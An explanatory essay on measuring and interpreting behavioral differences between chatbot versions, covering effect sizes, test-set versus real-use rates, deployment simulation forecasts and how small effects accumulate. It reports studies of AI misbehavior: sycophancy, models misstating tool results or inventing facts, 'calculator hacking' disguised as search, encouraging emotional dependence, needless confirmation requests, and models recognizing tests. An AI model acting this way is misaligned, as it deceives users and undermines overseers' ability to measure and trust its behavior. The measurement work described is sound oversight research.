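In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. They gave both the same prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used automated methods to look for differences they had not specified in advance. The preview used far more tables and mathematical notation, a change Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's.

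Kaplan cites a very different change, from a 2025 study in which Dickson trained nine open models on insecure computer code. After that training, the models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without it.

| Change | Old rate | New rate | h | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (invented example) | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.05 | below small |
| Tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 13.9% | 0.60 | medium |
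| Equations, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5.2% | 11.1% | 0.22 | small |
| Misaligned answers after training on insecure code | 0.07% | 0.68% | 0.11 | below small |

The largest effect in the table is a formatting habit, the use of tables in answers. Some users may find this a nuisance, especially if their software can't display tables, but few companies would hold back a release over it. The tenfold rise in misaligned answers falls below Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect, so a company that looked only at effects above that threshold would investigate the tables and the equations and ignore the misalignment.

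The formula for h reduces this problem by giving more weight to changes in rare behavior, but does not remove it. A rise of 1 percentage point gives an h of 0.02 if the old rate was 50%, 0.05 if it was 4%, and about 0.15 if it was 0.1%. Even so, a behavior that never occurred in the old version has to appear in about 1% of conversations before h reaches 0.2. That rate may be tolerable for a joke about goblins, but a company would want to act at a much lower rate if the model were encouraging people to stop taking prescribed medicine.

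The reason is that h measures how easy a difference is to detect. A company needs about 39,000 conversations per version to detect a rise from 50% to 51%, but only about 700 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. These figures use the previous section's formula, in which the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors. This makes h useful for planning a test. But both rises add ten conversations per 1,000. If each of those conversations does the same harm, the two changes are equally bad, even though the second has an h seven times as large. The difference in percentage points is usually a better starting point for weighing consequences.

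### What the spread refers to

In psychology, the standard deviation in d usually describes how much people differ from one another. If two groups are 0.5 standard deviations apart in anxiety, readers can compare that gap with the differences they see among people they know. Scores from a single version of a model vary because the prompts differ and the model's word choice is partly random, not because individuals differ. The tester controls both sources of variation.

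Suppose again that version B is 0.3 points warmer than version A. With a varied set of prompts, the standard deviation is 1.5, so d is 0.2. If the company tests only requests for emotional support, at a lower sampling temperature, the replies may be much more alike. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the gap stays at 0.3 points, d rises to 0.6, and the effect counts as "medium" instead of "small".

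The choice of prompts also affects h. Suppose the invented chatbot flatters only people who ask for advice, and they make up a quarter of the test conversations. In those conversations, the rate rises from 16% to 20%, which gives an h of 0.10 instead of 0.05. Both figures are correct, but a reader who knows only h can't tell which test produced it.

This makes it risky to compare a model's d with values from studies of people. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured gender differences in models on the six traits of HEXACO, a standard personality framework. For each model and language, it compared 400 runs in a female condition with 400 in a male one and divided the difference by the spread across runs. One model tested in Japanese had a d of 0.54 for emotionality, or about half a standard deviation of the variation in its own repeated answers. In a study of men and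 women, the same d would be relative to the variation among people, which may be much wider.

Dividing by the wrong quantity can also make an effect look enormous. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had language models sort 200 news articles by topic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 out of 1 without examples in the prompt and 0.87 with two. Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 10.98 for this improvement and attribute its size to near-zero variance in the scores without examples.

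Their confidence intervals suggest a different explanation, that d was calculated by dividing by the standard error instead of the spread from article to article. A model that is right about half the time has almost the widest possible spread, and dividing by it would give a d of about 0.8. Dividing by the standard error implied by the intervals gives about 12, close to the published figure. The same mistake would explain why Gemini Flash Lite has a d of 1.70, "very large" on their scale, for an improvement that was not significant (p = 0.23). This ratio grows with the number of test articles, so it can't serve as an effect size.

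When two models answer the same prompts, researchers can also divide the average difference between them by the standard deviation of the differences on individual prompts, which gives a variant of Cohen's d called d_z. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behavior in long conversations, uses d_z to compare four top-ranked models with nine others. By Cohen's cut-offs, 28 of the 36 comparisons show a large effect.

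Such labels depend on how often the two models show the behavior on the same prompts. In the invented example with shared prompts, B flattered on 100 prompts where A did not, and A flattered on 60 where B did not, so d_z is 0.05. Suppose instead that B had flattered on all of A's 160 prompts and on 40 others. The rates would still be 4% and 5%, but d_z would be 0.10. It would be larger only because the change is more consistent, which also makes the change easier to detect.

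Funder and Ozer give the example that if each additional year of education raised everyone's annual income by exactly one dollar, the correlation would be nearly perfect but the effect would be trivial. They recommend reporting the difference in its original units alongside any standardized measure. For model comparisons, it is just as important to report the standard deviation and say whether it describes variation across prompts, repeated answers or differences between paired answers.

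### Comparing a change with typical changes

Cut-offs like those of Gignac and Szodorai show whether an effect is larger than most published effects in its field. A company could judge a new version of a model similarly, by comparing its difference from earlier versions with how much those versions differed from one another.

Panzarella et al. (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, argue against judging an effect's size by comparing it with other effects in its field, because how unusual an effect is doesn't show how important it is. They contrast aspirin, which saved many lives despite a correlation of about .02, with Success for All, a reading program for schools in poor areas. Early evaluations of the program reported a very large effect, but pupils' academic performance did not meaningfully improve, and an independent study later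 found them doing worse than a comparison group. Publication bias also makes these comparisons unreliable. Journals prefer significant results, which tend to be larger, so the typical published effect is inflated, and by different amounts in different fields.

The surveys' thresholds also differ. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online textbook on effect sizes, lists several surveys whose thresholds for a "large" correlation range from .26 to .41.

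Comparisons with familiar effects can still help a reader who has no feeling for the scale. Funder and Ozer list several, including the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose (r = .11), the effect of ibuprofen and similar drugs on pain (r = .14), and the correlation between height and weight (r = .44). *Benchmarks* gives an example from education, based on work by Hill and colleagues. American children gain 0.97 standard deviations in reading between first and second grade, but only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. A program that adds 0.10 therefore equals little more than a month's progress for a first-grader, but more than a year's progress for a student about to finish high school.

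The two positions are closer than they seem. Comparing an effect with a year's schooling works because people already know roughly what a year of schooling is worth. A ranking among published effects lacks that reference point. For language models, a comparable reference point would be an earlier change whose consequences the company knows, such as an update that it withdrew after complaints. If the new version has moved half as far as that update did on the same test, the company has learned something useful, whether the difference is small, medium or large by Cohen's conventions.

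### How much model versions usually change

Findeis and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model versions, first published in September 2025 and later extended to models from 2026. They gave each model the same 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and measured 40 traits, using GPT-4o as the common reference. For each trait, they took the largest difference in "strength" between any two of a company's versions, then averaged these differences across traits. The average was 0.26 for three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.3-Chat), 0.13 for three versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro) and 0.13 for four versions of Claude (Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7). ChatGPT changed twice as much even though its releases were closer together in time.

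Strength reflects how consistently two models differ in a trait, not how much they differ, so these figures are not values of d or r and the cut-offs above do not apply to them.

The average also mixes trivial traits with important ones. Four formatting and length traits (bold and italic text, verbosity, structured formatting and conciseness) make up about two-fifths of ChatGPT's total. Gemini changed more than ChatGPT in how much it complimented the user (0.57 against 0.30), because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave far more compliments than its successors. The overall ranking puts the two in the opposite order, so it would mislead a company worried about flattery.

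The size of a measured difference also depends on the grader. Politeness fell by 0.65 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro when graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 0.20 when graded by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

If companies used such averages as their standard, a shift of 0.2 would be unremarkable for ChatGPT and unusually large for Claude, even though users of either would experience a similar change. A company whose past releases were more erratic would come to regard more change as normal. Companies can reasonably use past variation to decide which traits deserve a closer look, but not to show that a change is harmless.

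A change in a model could also be compared with the difference between competing models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to rate presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the ratings of Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus differed from their own earlier ratings by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, and from other models' ratings on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The spread between models is the nearest equivalent to the spread between people in psychology, and by that standard the drift is considerable. But part of the drift is ordinary randomness, because the measure compares single answers.

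Newer studies cover more recent models but fewer traits. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran fixed tests on four years of releases for a few dollars or less per model. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended mainly on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 models respond when a user adds "right?" to a question. Compared with a neutral question, this raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lowered it by 18 points in GPT-5.4 and by 28 in both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, it raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 42 in Opus 4.6, 32 in Fable 5 and 39 in Sonnet 5.5. Some of the recent differences may be due to the test, since the limit on answer length changed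 partway through the study.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend toward more sycophancy among 102 models released up to September 2026. It counted how many considerations in a model's first reply supported the user's initial leaning and how many opposed it. Like the percentage points in the study of "right?", these counts are meaningful without conversion to d, r or h, and a company can compare them directly between releases.

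## From a test-set difference to a rate in real use

Version B flattered the user in 5% of the company's test conversations, and version A in 4%. If the test conversations resemble real ones, and people hold 10 million conversations with the chatbot each day, version B would flatter users in about 100,000 more conversations a day than version A. Test conversations often don't resemble real ones, because developers fill many test sets with hard cases.

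### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives both a test-set rate and an estimated rate in real use for harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content aimed at people. On a set of "challenging" prompts, GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content 17.8% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that a grader would flag about 0.056% of the model's replies, a rate less than 1/300 as high. OpenAI built the challenging set around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. The 0.056% estimate also includes some replies that other safeguards block before users see them.

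Suppose GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy only in situations like those in the test. Such situations would then make up about 0.3% of its traffic. The previous version, GPT-5.4, failed 21.0% of the same prompts, 3.2 points more than GPT-5.5. Under this assumption, the improvement would prevent about 10 violations in every 100,000 replies.

The ratio between test-set and real-use rates depends on the behavior, so a company can't convert all its test results by dividing them by 300. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), lists both rates for GPT-5.4.

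| GPT-5.4 | Failures on challenging prompts | Flagged replies per 100,000 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content, but in real traffic, sexual content was eight times as common.

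The failure rate on challenging prompts can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Across three releases, 13 real rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction for 7 of them. Three of the other six were rates of extremist content, for which the test found no failures in any version and therefore no change.

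A test set made from old failures may also favor the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that older models score worse on one set of adversarial prompts because attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. A new version with different weaknesses would look better on such a set than it is.

The test settings also have to be representative of real use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of use happens there. The choice of setting can change the result considerably. Kaplan's retrained model looked almost unchanged with reasoning on but much worse with it off.

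### How the mix of topics changes a rate

The prevalence of a behavior is an average over everything people use the model for:

prevalence = Σ_k (share of conversations on topic k) × (trait rate on topic k).

A test set of hard cases deliberately changes the share of each kind of case. These shares also shift on their own in real use, and the effect can be as large as a difference between model versions.

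For its guidance study, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic aimed its new training at relationships because they are a much more common topic than spirituality and produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points.

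The other topics together must then have had a rate of about 6.8%. The table shows what would happen if relationships became twice as common a topic. Only the first row describes Anthropic's data.

| | Share about relationships | Rate on relationships | Rate on other topics | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 12% | 25% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Same model, new mix | 24% | 25% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
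| Less sycophantic model, new mix | 24% | 22% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

In the second row, sycophancy rises by more than 2 points although the model has not changed. In the third, the new model is less sycophantic on both kinds of topic, yet its overall rate is higher than the old model's. If the relationship share rose from 12% to about 17.5%, as it might during a Valentine's Day campaign, the overall rate would rise by 1 point, the same as the gap between versions A and B.

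The remedy is to compare both versions on the same mix of topics, either by giving them the same conversations or by weighting each version's per-topic rates by the same topic shares. It also helps to say which conversations the rate covers. For example, sycophantic guidance appeared in 9% of guidance conversations but only about 0.5% of all conversations in the sample.

The rate in real use also depends on how users behave. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Anthropic names pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where users pushed back 21% of the time, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. But if pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by 9 points, 6 points more pushback would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Unless pushback affects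 Claude much more strongly on this topic, most of the difference between relationships and other domains has other causes.

Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationships comes from a different and difficult sample. Anthropic took conversations that users had sent in as feedback and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so this setup makes it harder for the model to change course. The halving is good evidence of improvement under pressure, but it doesn't show that the rate in real conversations about relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%.

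### Replaying old conversations with the new model

OpenAI estimates prevalence before release with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversations as the test set. Williams and colleagues describe its five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed names and other identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
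2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each behavior and count how many replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

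If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1). The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing. Its precision depends mostly on K. With 10 flagged replies, the 95% interval for the expected number of flagged replies runs from about 5 to 18, whatever the value of N. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages.

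The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involved disallowed or sensitive content, including hate and the encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of deception. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic because the sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

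For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts six weeks later. No one on the team had looked at the real rates by then, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 replies, and anyone who knew which behaviors were common would get a high correlation.

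A harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates more accurately than assuming that nothing will change. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
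| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, and OpenAI could have learned from it that the behavior was about to triple. The forecast for emotional dependence was a slight fall, but the real rate rose two and a half times, an increase that would matter to anyone worried about the model's character.

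Over all 20 behaviors, the simulation did not beat the no-change assumption on the score that Williams and colleagues chose in advance. Their published rates give a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two for 5 behaviors, compared with 7 for the no-change assumption, but its largest error was 21-fold, compared with about 5-fold for the no-change assumption.

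The simulation did better where rates changed substantially. For 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than assuming no change. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for those behaviors, and a company doesn't know beforehand which they will be. The evidence on direction is more persuasive. For the 13 large changes in disallowed content, the simulation got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

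OpenAI's automated search for unknown misbehavior had one success, which was finding calculator hacking in a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release. In this behavior, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Running the search before launch would have revealed the behavior to OpenAI. But this is only one case, the behavior was fairly common, and the simulation later underestimated its rate 21-fold for GPT-5.4.

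Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Someone using the WildChat results to pick the better of two models on a given behavior would be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An outsider could learn roughly which failures are common this way, but not much about a small difference between versions.

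### Where the errors come from

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to separate errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users write. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any discrepancy in this test must come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

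Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A model that edits files or sends requests can't repeat those actions on live systems, so another language model has to invent the tools' responses. In a test with internal coding sessions, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

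*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more modest use of simulation at the digital bank Nubank. The bank's developers run batches of 100 simulated customer-service conversations to catch faults before customers meet them, but use live results to decide whether to deploy. This makes sense because a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations would be absent from more than a third of such batches.

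Traffic also changes over time. OpenAI found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week while one version was in use than it changed from one version to the next. Some of this variation may come from system prompt changes that OpenAI made in the same period. For the behaviors that varied most, the difference between versions was larger. OpenAI now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations, but even these can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

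Users adapt to a model's character as well as its abilities. The simulation covers one reply, so it can't show whether a more agreeable version would lead people to confide more or push back less in later messages. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. If the new one tends to match them, as Anthropic expects of Claude, the simulation will understate how much the two versions differ in traits such as warmth.

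Removing personal details can distort the labels. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to make up facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that the de-identification software was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. Graders can also wrongly flag acceptable replies. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.5's failure rate for hate was 13.2%, up from 5.7%, but OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If the true rate in ordinary traffic is 0.05%, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 2,000 will double the measured rate.

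Finally, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Replayed conversations are harder to recognize as tests than traditional test sets are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For traditional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The advantage is smaller for coding agents, at least with recent models. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because a difference in suspicion can look like a difference in character, OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had shown such signs. Astra's advantage in serious misbehavior remained.

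### Which differences survive a 1.5-fold error

Suppose the company knows from real traffic that version A flatters in 4% of conversations, and a simulation puts version B at 5%. If the simulation could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, B's true rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 7.5%, and half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5. The company can't tell from the simulation whether B flatters more often than A.

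A forecast that the rate will double is more informative, and a forecast that it will triple would still indicate an increase after allowing for the error seen in 17 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. Every forecast for GPT-5.4 that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 was too low, so a company should take a predicted increase seriously and be slower to trust a prediction that nothing will get worse. However, the behaviors OpenAI studied were all much rarer than flattery in the invented example, and forecasts for common behaviors may well be more accurate.

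The company can do better by simulating both versions on the same conversations. If the simulation understates both rates by the same factor, their ratio will still be right, although the difference in points will be too small. (A grader's false alarms work the other way, canceling in the difference but distorting the ratio.)

The harassment figures show the benefit of comparing simulated rates with each other. The real rate rose by 13% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the simulated rates, 37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000, suggest almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would misleadingly suggest a fall of a third, because the simulation underestimated both models' rates.

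Errors that affect only one version don't cancel out in a comparison. For sexual content, the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was nearly correct (56.2 per 100,000, against a real rate of 53.0), but the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was less than half the real rate (37.8 against 88.7). The simulation therefore predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but it rose by two-thirds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this kind of comparison, in which simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 differed significantly on two behaviors. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of behaviors, so one of the two differences could easily be a false alarm. At such low rates, only large relative changes are easy to detect. The formula for the minimum detectable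 difference gives about 235,000 replies from each version to reliably detect a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, if the two samples are separate.

Comparisons also have to use the same version of the simulation. The GPT-5.5 card forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies, and the GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6. OpenAI changed the simulation so much between the two cards that it considers their estimates incomparable, so these figures don't show that harassment fell by 85%.

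Flattery is easier to study than harassment because it is much more common. If versions A and B answered the same sample of recent conversations, and agreed as often as in the earlier example, about 3,100 conversations would be enough to reliably detect a rise from 4% to 5%. The result would apply to the conversations people were having with version A that month.

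## How small differences add up, and when they do not

A user who had one conversation with each version of the invented chatbot would probably not notice a difference in flattery, since the rates are 4% and 5%. But many people use a chatbot every day, and a large company serves millions of users. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether repetition makes small effects important, and some arguments on both sides apply to chatbots.

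### Abelson's paradox

In 1985 Robert Abelson calculated how well a baseball player's batting skill predicts the result of a single turn at bat. The correlation was only .056, so skill explained about 0.3% of the variance. This surprised him, because people in baseball treat batting skill as very important. Funder and Ozer point out that a player who gets a hit in 30% of his turns at bat earns millions of dollars more than one who gets a hit in 20%.

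The correlation is low because luck affects the result of a single at-bat much more than differences in skill do. If a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the standard deviation of one at-bat is about 0.43 for a player who hits a quarter of the time. Nearly all players average between 0.2 and 0.3, and a correlation of .056 implies a standard deviation between players of about 0.024. Over a season of about 550 at-bats, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so skill explains about 64% of the variance in players' results and the correlation rises to about .80.

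Funder and Ozer apply this reasoning to an agreeable student who has just moved into a dormitory. They suppose that agreeableness correlates at .05 with the success of any one social encounter. At 20 encounters a day, she has 550 encounters in 27.5 days, and by then her agreeableness should affect her popularity as noticeably as skill affects a batter's results over a season. The .05 is hypothetical, but in data from about 15,000 people, agreeableness correlated at .07 with enjoying a single situation.

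In 2022 Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow extended the argument to psychology in general, claiming that small effects become meaningful over time and at scale. In their reply, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022), Primbs, Pennington and colleagues warn that this claim could justify calling any effect important.

The argument has four premises when applied to chatbots. The model version has to cause the effect. The effect has to recur in the same direction across conversations. Other influences on the outcome have to cancel out over time, as a batter's luck does. And the consequences have to add up, as hits add up to runs, without fading or provoking a reaction.

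### When other influences do not cancel

In Abelson's example, the other influences cancel in the long run almost by definition, because he predicted players' hits from their true batting averages, and a true batting average is a player's long-run share of hits. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, object that psychologists usually predict one thing from another, such as social success from agreeableness. Many other causes then affect the outcome, and some are as stable as the one under study.

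Berggren and Flake divide the variance of an outcome into four parts. The predictor explains M_long, which is stable across occasions, and M_short, which is not. Other causes produce E_long and E_short, which are stable and unstable in the same way. The share that the predictor explains is

on one occasion: (M_long + M_short) / (M_long + M_short + E_long + E_short)

in the long run: M_long / (M_long + E_long).

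The second formula omits the unstable parts because they average out. Abelson's example has no E_long, so the explained share rises from 0.3% to about 75% after 1,000 at-bats and approaches 100% with more. If only 5% of the other variance were stable, the explained share after 1,000 at-bats would be about 6%, and if 1% were stable, it would be about 22%.

The explained share can also shrink. In one of Berggren and Flake's examples, a predictor explains 20% of the variance on one occasion but only 11% in the long run, because three-quarters of what it explains is unstable. This can happen when a passing mood affects both measurements. For instance, people having a good day may rate themselves as happier and more sociable than usual. A survey of chatbot users might have the same problem if people who feel lonely one week also chat more that week.

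But for a company choosing between two versions, the explained share matters less than how much would change if it moved everyone from A to B. Suppose each user has 500 conversations a year, or about ten a week. Version A then flatters the average user 20 times a year, and version B 25 times. If each version flatters all its users at the same rate, the correlation between the version and a user's yearly total is about .47, compared with .02 for a single conversation.

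Now suppose that a quarter of users always ask for advice and that the chatbot flatters only them, in 16% of their conversations with version A and 20% with version B. Because users differ consistently in how often they are flattered, the correlation between the version and a user's yearly total of flattering conversations is only about .06. The average user still gets 5 more flattering conversations a year from version B, as before.

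Berggren and Flake make a similar distinction for aspirin. In the studies they discuss, aspirin lowered the risk of a heart attack from 1.71% to 0.93%, a reduction of 46%, even though its correlation with heart attacks was tiny. The small correlation hardly matters because doctors can control who takes aspirin. A company can also control which version users get. Berggren and Flake's analysis is therefore a good reply to the claim that the version will become a major cause of how users' lives turn out, but it does not show that a count of flattering conversations is wrong.

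### Across people, for one person and across society

A small difference can add up in three ways, and each needs different evidence. The simplest is a total across people, such as the 100,000 extra flattering conversations in 10 million that version B would produce if real use resembled the test. Funder and Ozer describe a political consultant choosing between two television ads that differ in effectiveness by an r of .05. If 30 million people see the ad and about half of them find it persuasive, the better ad persuades about 1.5 million more people. This total doesn't depend on anyone seeing the ad twice, so it doesn't matter whether the effect wears off with repetition.

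A total or average does not show how an effect is distributed. Funder and Ozer mention a program that raised students' grades by an average of 0.1 points on a four-point scale by teaching them that ability can grow. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that this could mean a full point for one student in ten and nothing for the rest. Similarly, 100,000 additional flattering conversations could mean one each for 100,000 people or 20 each for 5,000. If flattery does harm mainly through repetition, the second case is worse.

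For one person, a small risk adds up over many conversations. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance of meeting it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the share of conversations in which a model encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. For a user who has 500 conversations a year, the chance of at least one such failure rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. This measure is less helpful for common behavior. If users meet flattery an average of 20 times a year with one version of a chatbot and 25 times with another, nearly all of them would meet it at least once with either version, so the average counts are more informative.

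Real risks are rarely spread so evenly. If the medical failure affects only the one in ten users who discuss medicines, but affects them ten times as often, the total number of failures stays the same. Those users' yearly chance of meeting the failure rises from 39% with the old version to 63% with the new one, while everyone else's chance is zero. Across all users, the share who meet the failure rises from 3.9% to 6.3%.

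A small difference may matter across society because one model has the same bias everywhere. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each take people's side a little too often or not often enough. If their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average error will typically be about 0.1 points (10/√10,000). A single model that takes people's side 1 point too often is more accurate than about nine in ten of these advisers. But if it replaced them all, the average error would be ten times as large.

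The contrast is smaller in practice, because human advisers also share biases. Friends, for example, often take each other's side. People also use models from several companies, whose errors may partly cancel out. But cancellation helps only with collective outcomes, such as an election or the price of a stock. If one friend wrongly tells a woman to leave her husband, and another wrongly tells a man to stay with his wife, the errors cancel in the average, but both people got bad advice. A shared bias is therefore more worrying in a model's answers about politics than in its comments on users' poems.

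### What might make an effect grow or fade

Total exposure is easy to calculate, but its effect on a person may not grow in proportion. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, complain that researchers tend to mention only the mechanisms that would make their effects larger. In early 2022, they found that 31 of the 48 papers citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of an effect, and that none of the 48 considered an argument against the effect's importance.

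Anvari and colleagues list mechanisms that make small differences add up and others that prevent it. The table pairs some of their examples from psychology with conjectured equivalents for chatbots.

| Mechanism | Example from psychology | Conjecture about chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many people who share a stereotype influence its target more than one person does | A user hears in one conversation after another that he is in the right |
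| Cascades | Facebook messages about voting also influenced the recipients' close friends | A user who feels vindicated persuades his friends to take his side |
| Interaction (amplifying) | A program on how ability can grow had larger effects on at-risk students | Flattery affects isolated users more because nobody else contradicts the chatbot |
| Habituation | A reward loses its effect with repetition | Users stop noticing the praise at the start of each answer |
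| Counteracting responses | People try to prove a stereotype about them wrong | Users discount the praise or ask for criticism |
| Homeostasis | People's well-being tends to return to its usual level after a change in their lives | A boost in confidence is gone the next day |

Whether the effects of flattery add up or fade as users get used to it may depend on the kind of flattery. Users can easily learn to ignore "Great question!", but they may not recognize flattery when the chatbot agrees that their partner is at fault, because it looks like an honest answer. Habituation can also weaken the effect of desirable traits. If a more cautious version adds a warning to every answer, users may stop reading the warnings, including the few that matter.

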